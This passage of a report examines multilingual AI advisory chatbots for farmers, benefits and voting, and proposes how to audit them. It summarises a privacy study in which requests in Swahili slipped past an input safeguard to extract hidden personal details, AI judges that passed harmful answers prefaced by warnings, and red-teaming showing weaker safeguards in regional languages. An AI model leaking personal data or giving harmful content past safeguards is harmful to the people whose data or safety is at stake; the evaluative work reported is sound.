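
The services averaged a score of 60. In 60 Decibels' other surveys of digital farm services, the average was 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. Women gave higher scores than men. Farmers who would not recommend a service mainly complained that the information was incomplete or irrelevant to them.

A third of the farmers surveyed found some of the information hard to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so. The figure would probably be higher among farmers at large, because 30% of those surveyed had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, a larger share than among smallholders generally. Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global's *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (2025) explains that AIEP set out to reach people with little literacy or digital skill. The survey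 therefore provides the least evidence about the farmers AIEP designed the services for.

It also does not show whether the advice was right. A complaint about relevance may reflect an error like the one about mushrooms, but farmers would not know to complain if the advice left out an exception. Whether farmers applied the advice is also ambiguous evidence of whether they believed it, because half of those who had not applied it said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies.

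Collis and colleagues call the results a first encouraging sign and say that partners are preparing studies of yields and incomes. Those studies will examine whether farmers benefit, which is a separate question from whether a Swahili answer includes the conditions stated in an English planting guide.

### Matching farmers' actions to FarmerChat's answers

A second survey, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), dealt more directly with the answers. Interviewers phoned 450 randomly chosen FarmerChat users in Kenya in July and August 2025. These users were even better educated than those in the first survey, with 51% having been to university, polytechnic or beyond and only 1% having no schooling.

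Respondents were also very positive about FarmerChat. Its net promoter score was 63, 94% said it had answered their questions completely, and 82% of those asked called its advice very trustworthy. Just over a third did not find all of the advice easy to understand, most often because the language was too difficult. One woman asked for simpler English words, so at least some respondents were reading answers in English, and their ratings are not evidence about translation.

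Only eight people, under 2% of the sample, mentioned inaccurate information as a problem. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because farmers can report only the errors they notice.

Part of the study, unusually, used FarmerChat's own records. Digital Green supplied the last three questions from each of 7,131 users, with the answers. Interviewers, who saw only the questions, reminded each farmer of a question, asked what the farmer had done as a result, and wrote down the reply. 60 Decibels then compared the reported actions with the advice FarmerChat had given.

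| Stage | Share of the 450 farmers |
|---|---|
| Remembered at least one of the questions | 96% |
| Said they had acted on the answer | 66% |
| Described an action that fully or partly matched the answer | 49% |

This is better evidence of use than asking people whether they follow the advice, because the farmers could not see what they were supposed to have done. A fifth of those who had acted described something that did not match the advice at all. One farmer had bought pesticide after FarmerChat recommended setting up a unit to rear black soldier flies.

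However, the comparison measures whether farmers followed the answer, not whether the answer matched its source. If FarmerChat had recommended twice the correct amount of urea and a farmer had spread exactly that, 60 Decibels would have recorded a complete match. The two most common improvements farmers reported, along with better livestock feed, involved fertiliser and pesticides, where quantity matters a great deal.

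Errors can also reach people other than the person who asked. Almost four in five users had passed on advice in the previous month, and about a third of those who did had shared it with more than ten people. People who hear the advice second-hand have no link, warning label or record of the original question.

Some farmers check FarmerChat's advice themselves. A 32-year-old man told the interviewers that he confirms its recommendations with an agrovet, a shop that sells farm supplies, before he applies them. The shopkeeper can recognize that a dose is too high without seeing FarmerChat's source. This will catch some dangerous advice, but the shop may not be the best judge of whether a farmer needs pesticide, because it profits from selling it.

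### Accuracy tests by developers

Developers of farm services do test accuracy, but their published results are often hard to interpret. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes a phone service for Telugu-speaking farmers by the Indian company Farm Vaidya. Ramadugo is the company's chief executive, and Babu is affiliated with the International Food Policy Research Institute, which advised the project. They are nevertheless frank about the service's early failures. Open speech recognition models got half or more of the words wrong on noisy farms, and the system sometimes gave incomplete answers or wrong doses, or failed to ask an essential question first.

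Farm Vaidya responded by restricting the sources to verified advice from universities and government, collecting more than 5,000 local words for crops and pests, and rewriting its prompts so the system asks for missing details. It also wrote over 5,000 test questions and answers covering more than 100 crops, and used them to choose a language model. In field trials, farmers spoke to the service in Telugu and Tamil for more than 5,000 minutes. Babu and Ramadugo say the trials were meant to validate accuracy, but they give no accuracy figure, so readers cannot tell how often the service still gives wrong doses. They call for mandatory transparency and independent audits of AI used in farming.

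*Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant for farmers who write in Urdu, Punjabi or Sindhi. It translates their messages into English, combines readings from sensors in their fields with weather, prices and retrieved passages, and replies in their language. Its evaluation covers both checks that users cannot make. One automatic method scores how faithful the answers are to the retrieved sources, and two others, including CometKiwi, score the translations. A language model also rates the replies, because the developers considered it impractical to collect many expert ratings. These tests are sensible to run every week, but they have the usual weaknesses of automatic scores.

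### Millions of questions to Kisan e-Mitra

India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot works on a much larger scale. It answers questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays more than 90 million farmers 6,000 rupees each a year. A farmer might ask how to register or why a payment has not arrived. The government launched it in September 2023, and the non-profit Wadhwani AI and its partners added language models in February 2024.

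Wadhwani AI's *Empowering millions of Indian farmers with instant AI chatbot support* describes a chatbot that sorts each question into one of 49 categories, uses Bhashini's translation model to work in 11 languages, and fills a preset reply with details from the farmer's record. Farmers can also tap a common question instead of typing or speaking.

Bilingual reviewers can check preset replies like these in advance, though Wadhwani AI does not say whether anyone did. Even with reviewed replies, the chatbot could give the wrong one, for example by explaining how to register when a farmer asks why his payments have stopped. The farmer can check some answers without knowing English. If the chatbot says a payment has gone through, he can look at his bank balance, but he has no similar way to check an answer about why he is not eligible.

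In February 2026, members of India's parliament asked whether the government had evaluated the outcomes of its digital farming projects, including Kisan e-Mitra. The reply, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026), says that the government evaluates them consistently. For Kisan e-Mitra, it gives only the number of languages supported, a daily average of over 8,000 questions and a total of more than 9.5 million. Wadhwani AI calls the answers accurate but also gives no accuracy rate.

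Even the usage figures are hard to reconcile. Apolitical, a network for public servants, cites government figures from April 2025 of over 20,000 questions a day and more than 9.2 million in total. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, put the total at more than 9.3 million in December. At 8,000 questions a day, the ten months from April to February should have added about 2.4 million, but the total rose by only about 300,000. The offices may have counted different things or repeated old numbers. Anyone who cites such totals as evidence of success should first find out what they count.

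By August 2026, India had a broader farming assistant, Bharat-VISTAAR, which covers weather, pests, prices and 18 government schemes. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers* (2026) reported that the assistant had handled over 7.2 million questions from more than 300,000 farmers. The same article says a minister told parliament that the government had not specifically assessed the overall impact of AI in farming.

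### Voting questions in English and Spanish

The most detailed comparison of answers in two languages concerns American elections. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, put the same questions to six chatbots in English and Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the results for ten states: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah.

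For each state, the team wrote 15 ordinary voting questions, with advice from current and former election officials. Seven questions, such as how to vote by mail, were the same for every state, and eight concerned the state's own rules. Another five questions per state contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting by noncitizens. The team asked six chatbots all 20 questions for each of ten states in two languages, and collected 2,400 responses.

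The team used the versions that people get without paying, turned on web search and asked each question once in a fresh conversation. Before scoring the ordinary questions, researchers wrote out a full answer to each from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes in the law. A language model flagged possible errors in the responses, and seven analysts then placed each one in a category:

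- **Complete and accurate:** the response is correct, current and sufficient for the question.
- **Incomplete or unclear:** the main answer is correct, but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected.
- **Outdated:** the response presents old dates or superseded rules as current.
- **Inaccurate:** the response contradicts the reference answer, invents a requirement or presents a conditional outcome as automatic.

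Analysts independently reviewed 300 of the responses to test whether the scoring was consistent. They also compared 300 English and Spanish responses side by side, taken from the questions where scores differed most between the two languages, to check that the differences were real.

In English, 71% of responses to the ordinary questions were complete and accurate, compared with 55% in Spanish. All six chatbots did worse in Spanish, though by very different amounts.

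| Chatbot | Complete and accurate, English | Complete and accurate, Spanish | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

Gemini's result shows why an operator should test each language separately. A team that tested only in English would have found Gemini almost as good as GPT-5.5 and missed that its Spanish answers were much less reliable.

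A gap of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance, given 900 ordinary answers in each language. Results for one chatbot in one state are much less reliable because they come from only 15 questions per language.

### Correct answers with parts missing

About 64% of the fall in Spanish came from incomplete, ambiguous or hedging answers, which rose from roughly one in six responses in English to more than a quarter in Spanish. Outdated and inaccurate answers together rose from 12% to 18%.

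The chatbots most often failed by leaving out information. Spanish speakers more often received the right basic answer without the conditions, exceptions or steps they needed to act on it. Some responses left out a deadline, and others did not mention that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count later if the voter proves eligible. The Spanish responses were about as long as the English ones or longer, so length does not explain the omissions.

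Whether people can vote by mail in a given state was one of the simplest questions, but it had one of the widest gaps between English and Spanish. The chatbots gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Muse Spark gave a complete answer in Spanish only for Arizona.

Answers in either language can also omit an exception unless the user knows to ask about it. Utah requires voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by verifying the signature. When the team asked about this rule, 10 of 12 responses explained the alternative. When it asked three other questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the number, and 4 of those 9 explained the alternative.

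De la Fuente and colleagues also found that literal translation made some Spanish answers worse. For instance, responses confused polling places with county election offices. A voter could take a ballot to the wrong building because of this wording, even if the chatbot found the correct rule.

Some errors did not depend on language. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to resolve a problem with a signature. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one language. Some of these answers may have faithfully repeated outdated pages. The study compares answers with the law, not with the pages the chatbots cited, so it measures truth and completeness rather than faithfulness to those pages.

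### Why false claims produced a smaller gap

The chatbots refuted false and misleading claims almost as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%). They endorsed the claim in seven of 300 Spanish responses and four of 300 English ones. The chatbot Muse Spark refuted more claims in Spanish than in English.

De la Fuente and colleagues think the chatbots benefited from extensive press coverage and fact-checking of past controversies. The scoring probably contributed too, because a response can refute a claim with one clear statement but must include every deadline and exception to explain how to vote by mail. Small omissions therefore lower scores more on the ordinary questions. The scoring method also differed in that a language model classified these responses and analysts checked only 5% of them, judging 92% to 100% of the model's decisions correct.

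Spanish responses also gave users less evidence. One in six Spanish responses to disputed claims had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English. The chatbots directed people to official sources in 81% of English responses and 69% of Spanish ones. New false claims were rare, at around 2%, but appeared twice as often in Spanish as in English.

A missing link may also signal a worse answer. On the ordinary questions, only a third of the responses without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The chatbot had probably answered from memory without searching the web. An operator can detect this automatically and have the system search before it replies. Among responses with citations, neither the number nor the type of sources predicted accuracy. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest pages and Gemini the most, yet they had the two highest scores in English.

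### What the election study cannot separate

The team tested general chatbots with web search and recorded their final answers and the sources they cited. Switching from English to Spanish could have changed whether a chatbot searched, which pages it found, how it understood them and how it worded the answer. An exception missing from the answer could have been lost at any of these points. The 16-point gap therefore measures what a Spanish-speaking voter would experience, not how much a translation step removes. A system that translates the question into English, searches, and translates the answer back might do better because it searches in English, or worse because it translates the answer badly.

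The chatbots used similar types of sources in English and Spanish, so reliance on partisan or commercial sites is less likely to explain why the Spanish answers were worse. The chatbots may still have read different pages in each language. To isolate the effect of writing the answer in Spanish, researchers would have to give a chatbot the same English passages and ask it to answer once in each language.

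Several other limits affect how far the percentages apply elsewhere. The team chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or disputes, where outdated answers are more likely. It reached five of the chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have, and had to type the questions to Muse Spark by hand. Real voters can also ask follow-up questions, which might prompt the chatbot to supply a missing deadline or lead to more errors. Companies can also change their products between June and an election in November.

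In 2024, before ISD's test, the newsrooms Proof News and Factchequeado tested several models in Spanish and English with researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study. Salomon and Burke (2024) reported in *Latino voters say they're being targeted by AI-generated ads in Spanish* that more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. When asked about Arizona's "federal only" voters, Claude told the user to contact the authorities in their country, such as Mexico or Venezuela. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so comparing their percentages does not show how much chatbots have improved.

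Election rules are also unusually well documented. ISD's researchers warn that chatbots may do worse on public procedures that get less attention from officials and journalists. These could include applications for asylum and residence permits, and people who ask about them often speak languages with far less online text than Spanish.

### Food assistance in Spanish

Many American public services are not yet at a stage where anyone could measure such a gap. In the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (2024), Salas, Rivera and Singh at Rutgers University reviewed 56 state and territory websites for SNAP, the federal programme that helps low-income families buy food. Only 11 had a chatbot, and only four of those chatbots worked in Spanish.

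Some of the Spanish chatbots gave answers equivalent to the English ones. Others could not distinguish "when" from "how", or picked out the word "SNAP" and replied with a link to a page in English. One did not recognize "SNAP". These seem like failures of simple keyword programs, and a current language model would probably avoid most of them. The link to an English page is a more lasting problem, because a system can find the right document and still leave a Spanish speaker without an answer.

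The researchers visited the sites by hand and described what they found, but did not measure how often each chatbot was wrong. The study came out in October 2025, according to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, but the counts date from 2024, and states may have added or replaced chatbots since.

The Rutgers team also built a bilingual assistant for New Jersey, whose SNAP website had no chatbot and sent people who did not read English to Google's translation service. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Working Toward an Equitable Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* (2025) describes the prototype. The assistant divides the website's text into short pieces, finds the piece that best fits a question, and has an OpenAI model answer directly in the language of the question, using vocabulary a 13- or 14-year-old would know.

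A bilingual caseworker can trace each answer to specific English wording on the original site, but a family that reads only Spanish cannot use that wording. The answers also use simpler vocabulary than the site, so reviewers would also need to check that they keep all of its conditions.

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (2026) announces the final report of a project that compared a prototype chatbot's accuracy and readability in English and Spanish. The announcement gives no scores. It recommends a pilot with dedicated bilingual quality checks and a way for users to reach a person.

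### Better than the help people have now?

Supporters of these services can accept much of this criticism and still argue for launching them, because an imperfect answer in Kannada may help a farmer more than an accurate English manual the farmer cannot read. To assess this argument, we need to know what help people would get otherwise.

Expert help is often scarce. India has fewer than one government farm adviser for every 750 farmers, and Kenya has fewer than one for every 1,000, according to figures cited by Collis and colleagues. Among the FarmerChat users, 83% had never had access to a similar service, and 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative. Before Kisan e-Mitra, a farmer with a question about a payment often had to travel to an office, which could cost a day's earnings, according to Apolitical. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) cites a Legal Services Corporation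 finding that low-income people in the United States get no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems.

These figures show a need, but not that a chatbot meets it. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* also found that systems for searching American benefit rules worked much less well for one style of wording than for the other. The test used 25 pairs of questions, each pair asking about the same need in different words. People with access to a service can therefore still get worse answers because of how they speak, even when no translation is involved.

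People without a chatbot also have other sources of information. FarmerChat users named friends and family, social media, farm advisers and supply shops as sources they trust. Some of this advice is surely wrong too, but a neighbour can ask about the field, and a clerk can look at the applicant's papers. The best comparison would put the same questions to the chatbot and to the people farmers would otherwise ask, and have experts score the answers without knowing which source gave them.

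One trial compared AI with human advice by measuring how much of it farmers listened to. The non-profit PxD randomly assigned coffee farmers to weekly phone messages with human-written advice in a human voice, AI-written advice in an AI voice, or AI-written advice in a human voice. In preliminary results, farmers listened to slightly more of the AI-written messages. This suggests that AI-written advice need not put farmers off, but it does not show that the advice was correct, because farmers could listen just as long to a clear message that gave the wrong dose.

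Even without such a comparison, a simple calculation shows what the access argument depends on. Let B be the benefit of a good answer and H the harm of a bad one, both compared with what would have happened without the service. On average, the service helps if

share of good answers × B > share of bad answers × H

We can use ISD's figures to calculate how large H can be, as a multiple of B, before a chatbot does more harm than good. The result depends on how we count incomplete answers.

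| If an incomplete answer is | Largest acceptable H / B, English | Largest acceptable H / B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| neither helpful nor harmful | 71 / 12 ≈ 5.9 | 55 / 18 ≈ 3.1 |
| as harmful as a wrong one | 71 / 29 ≈ 2.4 | 55 / 45 ≈ 1.2 |

If incomplete answers do no harm, a Spanish speaker gains on average as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about three times the benefit of a good one. If leaving out a deadline is as bad as giving a false one, that margin almost disappears. The calculation treats all questions alike, and the rates come from states where mistakes were especially likely, but it shows that the margin is smaller for people who ask in Spanish.

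The published results for the farm services don't provide enough information to fill in this formula. Neither a net promoter score of 60 nor a count of 9.5 million questions measures the share of good answers. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a study of how a WhatsApp assistant affects farmers and local service providers in Kenya. Such a study could show whether farmers do better with the assistant than without it. But it could find an overall benefit even if some farmers receive harmful advice, because good planting dates for many can outweigh a wrong pesticide dose for a few.

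## How a service could be audited for its users

An average benefit can hide harmful answers, so someone has to check individual answers. An audit could do this for users like Vijayalakshmi. The service would keep the text at every step, and bilingual reviewers would compare a random sample of final answers with their source passages. The auditor would also ask the same questions in every language and use automatic checks to pick out more answers for the reviewers to read.

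Researchers have tried most of these parts separately, but no public service appears to have published an audit that combines them.

| Part of the audit | What people have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the text at every step | Developers' tools that return the intermediate texts, and experiments that measure each step | Opening the logs of a live public service to an outside auditor |
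| Bilingual review | Scoring chatbot answers by type and severity of error in many languages | Scoring the facts, certainty, conditions and refusals in translated answers against the source passage |
| Matched questions | Tests of general chatbots in two to 14 languages | Regular tests of a public service in every language it offers |
| Automatic selection of further cases | Measuring how many translation errors a check finds | Adding a random sample of the answers that the check passed |

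### A record of every step

For a spoken question about a widow's pension, the log would need to contain:

- the recording and its transcript
- the English translation of the question
- the retrieved passages, with the date of the copy they came from
- the English draft, with any code such as NOT_FOUND
- the final answer, including any shortened audio version
- the versions of the models and prompts that produced these texts

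An auditor who finds a wrong answer can correct one text at a time and rerun the later steps. Suppose a farmer in Bihar asked about mushrooms and the transcript has "mosquitoes". The auditor corrects the transcript. If the new answer is right, the speech recogniser was at fault. If it is still wrong, the auditor also corrects the English question and, if that doesn't fix the answer, supplies the right passage. Because models can give different answers to the same input, the auditor needs to repeat each rerun a few times.

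*Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows why measuring each step matters. The researchers studied leaks of personal data rather than wrong answers, but their method of locating a fault would work for both. They wrote 100 English documents, such as medical notes and customer support tickets, hid one invented personal detail in each, and tried to extract these details with 1,500 requests in five languages.

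The system had two safeguards. A language model first read each request and could block it. After the system retrieved documents and wrote an answer, a simple filter looked for email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. It stopped all of those from leaking, but it was not designed to catch names and addresses, which were the hidden details in 40 of the documents.

| Language of the request | Names and addresses leaked, output filter only | Requests blocked by the input check | Names and addresses leaked, both safeguards |
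|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| German | 31 of 40 | 96% | 0 of 40 |
| Arabic | 30 of 40 | 96% | 3 of 40 |
| Chinese | 25 of 40 | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| Swahili | 17 of 40 | 77% | 7 of 40 |

Swahili looked like the safest language with only the output filter, but it had the most leaks with both safeguards. An auditor who saw only the final answers might have blamed the retrieval or the writing, but those steps leaked least in Swahili. The input check was the weak point, letting through almost a quarter of the Swahili requests.

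The cause is less certain than the location. Li and colleagues suspect that translation made some requests look harmless to the input check, which received only the request, while the answering model also received the document. Translating the Swahili requests back into English before the check did not help. However, the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, translated the requests in both directions, checked them and wrote the answers, so its weaknesses could explain the result. Another model, Mistral 7B, blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 requests, but it may block almost everything, including harmless questions, which the team did not test.

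The team also used a method close to correcting one text at a time. They took 17 requests that a different version of the input check had let through and reran the check with the relevant document added. It blocked 15. An auditor of a pension service could likewise test whether a faulty safeguard works once it has the right information.

Logs like these contain sensitive information, such as a widow's income or a woman's report of harassment. Removing personal details automatically would help, but a program that looks only for patterns such as phone numbers would miss names and addresses, as the output filter did. Deleting the recordings would protect users better but would keep auditors from finding mistakes in speech recognition.

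One compromise is to keep complete records for a random share of conversations, chosen before anyone has seen the answers, and delete them after the audit. Reviewers could read them on a secure system and take away only their scores. The service would need to tell users in their own language what it keeps, and let them refuse. If many users of a harassment helpline refuse, the remaining records will no longer represent its users, and the auditor would have to rely more on test questions that contain no real person's details.

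### Scoring answers against their sources

The reviewers' main task would be to read the source passage and the final answer side by side. With separate scores for each type of error, the operator would know what to repair.

| What the reviewer scores | What the reviewer checks | Example of a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Names, amounts and dates match the passage | A monthly pension of 12,000 rupees instead of 1,200 |
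| Certainty | The answer sounds as certain as the passage | "Receives" instead of "may receive" |
| Conditions | Every relevant condition and exception is there | No mention that a second pension rules her out |
| Refusals and missing answers | The user can tell a refusal, a gap in the sources and a "no" apart | "You are not entitled" when the passages do not mention remarriage |

The reviewers would also check whether the passage was relevant and current.

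European and North American broadcasters have used a similar scheme to assess news answers. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists scored 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They recorded no issue, some issues or a significant issue, which the study defines as one that "could materially mislead the user".

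The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems affected 31%, factual errors 20% and missing context 14%. From the separate scores, they could also see that Gemini's main problem was sourcing, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the other three assistants. They checked whether the cited sources supported the claims, but they did not measure what translation changed.

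A service that gives medical or financial advice would need a stricter scale of harm. An auditor could give 1 point for an awkward phrase, 5 for an error that could waste someone's time and 25 for one that could harm their health or lose them money or a legal right. People who know the consequences, such as agronomists and benefits clerks, should help classify the errors. The auditor should also report the share of answers with a serious error, because fifty awkward phrases in Hindi and two dangerous doses in Kannada would both total 50 points.

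National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, have examined whether a language model could do the work of human reviewers. In 2025, institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts about matters such as privacy and violent crime. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

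A later joint test covered AI agents, which can use tools such as email. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. Both tests measured whether models behaved safely, not whether answers matched a source, so these rates do not apply to a pension service. But they suggest an operator should compare an AI judge with human reviewers in each language before trusting its scores.

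Human reviewers also make mistakes. Vij and colleagues say that reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and that few people were available to cross-check the results in most languages. In an audit, two people could score each answer independently, and a third could settle serious disagreements. The auditor could then publish how often the first two agreed.

Reviewers should not see an AI judge's verdict before they give their own. After feedback on the earlier test, the institutes kept the AI verdicts out of the reviewers' main scoring sheet. It would also make sense to hide the English draft until the reviewer has finished, because someone who has just seen a correct draft may read its meaning into a faulty Kannada sentence.

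A reviewer needs to know the local rules as well as the language. In the 2025 test, Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use became invalid. A Kannada speaker who reviews pension answers likewise needs to know the rules in Karnataka.

### Asking the same questions in every language

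A random sample shows how well a service handles the questions people ask. It is less useful for comparing languages, because Kannada speakers might ask about complicated pension rules while Hindi speakers ask about opening hours. Matched questions remove that difference, as in the election study. The auditor could write one reference answer per question from the source passage and have reviewers score the replies in every language against it.

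A mistranslated test question can make a good service look bad. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* shows how large this effect can be on a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems. GPT-5 initially solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because French speakers can write two thousand as "2.000", which the marking program read as 2. Fixing this reduced the gap to 7.6 points, and correcting faulty questions further reduced it to 1.2 points, or three questions.

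Some of the faults reversed the meaning, as when the German version of a question about how many girls were not in the scouts omitted the "not". Formatting caused an even larger error in Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. Its score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the scoring program could read them.

Some gaps remained after all the corrections. The open model GPT OSS 20B solved 99.6% of the problems in English but only 81.2% in Swahili. An auditor should therefore check the questions before dismissing a poor result in one language as a translation problem.

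The paper also describes a way to find faulty questions. If most of the strong models fail a translated question, the team has a model translate it again, checks that the facts are unchanged, and sees whether the models can now solve it. The method would also work for a service's test questions, but it misses errors when models can still guess the right answer. It also requires models that already do well on the task. A bilingual reviewer should therefore read every question before the test begins, which is manageable for a set of 100.

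Li and colleagues' privacy test had the same problem. Qwen reduced 43% to 67% of the direct requests in Chinese, German and Swahili to fragments of fewer than 30 characters. Identifying details such as project names stayed intact only about 70% of the time. The system's searches were less successful outside English, partly because the test questions were damaged.

Native speakers could write some of the questions in their own languages, and others could translate them into English. The set would then include local words like the Bengali farmers' "magra", which translating English questions would be unlikely to produce. In 2025, Singapore ran a red-teaming challenge designed for its region, in which people deliberately tried to make AI systems fail. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the challenge covered ten Asia-Pacific languages in nine countries, and that safeguards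 were weaker in the regional languages than in English.

### How many answers to read

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen Kannada answers and find no serious error. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share p of all answers contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

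If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no serious errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked. For a service that sends 50,000 answers a day, a rate of 1% would still mean 500 serious errors a day.

If the reviewers do find errors, the auditor can calculate a range with the Wilson formula, where p is now the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

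range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Serious errors in 300 answers | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| 15 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% |

Small samples provide only weak evidence. The privacy test found no leaks from 40 documents in English, Chinese or German when both safeguards were on, but Li and colleagues calculate that the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6.3%.

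Auditing ten languages requires ten such samples, or 3,000 answers in total. Suppose an auditor instead took only 30 answers from each language, and the service made no errors in nine languages but serious errors in 10% of its answers in the tenth. The 300 answers would contain about three errors, and the auditor would report an overall rate of 1%. That rate would be roughly right for the service as a whole, but the rate for speakers of the tenth language would be ten times as high.

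Comparing error rates between two languages takes even more answers. An auditor would need about 1,100 answers per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, and 300 per language would be too few to detect it reliably. The joint test of AI agents had 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks. Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

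Automatic checks such as back-translation or AskQE can help reviewers find more of the errors, but the answers they flag are not a random sample. If a service gives 10,000 Kannada answers in a month and a check flags 500 of them, the auditor also has to sample the 9,500 that passed.

| Group | Answers | Answers reviewed | Serious errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
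| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 95 |

The estimated total is 245 errors, or 2.5% of all answers, and the check caught about 61% of them. Without the second row, the auditor would not know that the check had missed an estimated 95. That estimate is uncertain, since three errors in 300 reviewed answers are consistent with anything from about 30 to 275 missed errors. A service that wants to rely on the check would need to review more of the answers the check passed.

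### Who should audit, and who should pay

An operator should test its own service, but its users need someone else to confirm the results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an independent evaluator must be free to choose its methods and report its findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. It must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have enough support to keep operating.

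Joint tests by national institutes do not always meet these conditions. The tests began in late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. One benchmark covered 14 languages, but Singapore AISI says the aim was to learn how to test together rather than to produce new results. The network now has ten members, according to UK AISI (2026). Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one on agents in July 2025.

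In that exercise, Kenya's researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, translated material into Kiswahili and scored the answers. Singapore ran the tasks and provided the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. Canada, a much richer country, had no documented role in running models either, so money alone does not explain the arrangement. The published records do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

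If the operator chooses the answers, sends them in a spreadsheet and has to approve the report, a team of Kannada reviewers provides language skills but does not control the audit. An independent auditor would draw a random sample from the complete log. It could also phone the service like any other user and ask its own test questions. The operator could not choose which answers the auditor heard on these calls, although the calls would not show which step had failed.

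An auditor hired by the operator has another conflict of interest, because it may want to be hired again. The operator could instead pay a fixed fee to a regulator or an independent fund, which would choose the auditor. A government or foundation that pays for a service could reserve part of the budget for audits, though that funder may also want the project to look successful. Funding should last several years, because a new model or translation system can suddenly change the answers. All 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied depended on temporary resources.

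Few operators currently have to accept any of this. In February 2026, leading AI companies endorsed the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, both of which Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary. One is to strengthen multilingual evaluations, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. A government that buys a public service has more power, because it can require the audit in the contract.

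### Complaints, published results and withdrawal

Users should be able to report a wrong answer in their own language, by voice if they cannot read. After each answer, the service could give a short reference number or let the user press a key to complain. Either would link the complaint to the log, so the user would not have to remember the answer's exact wording. A bilingual staff member should reply and contact other users who received the same error, if the service can still reach them.

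Complaints reveal errors that users discover later, for example when an office rejects an application. They cannot replace the random sample, because users miss many errors. If there are few complaints in a language, the answers may be good, or users may not know how to complain.

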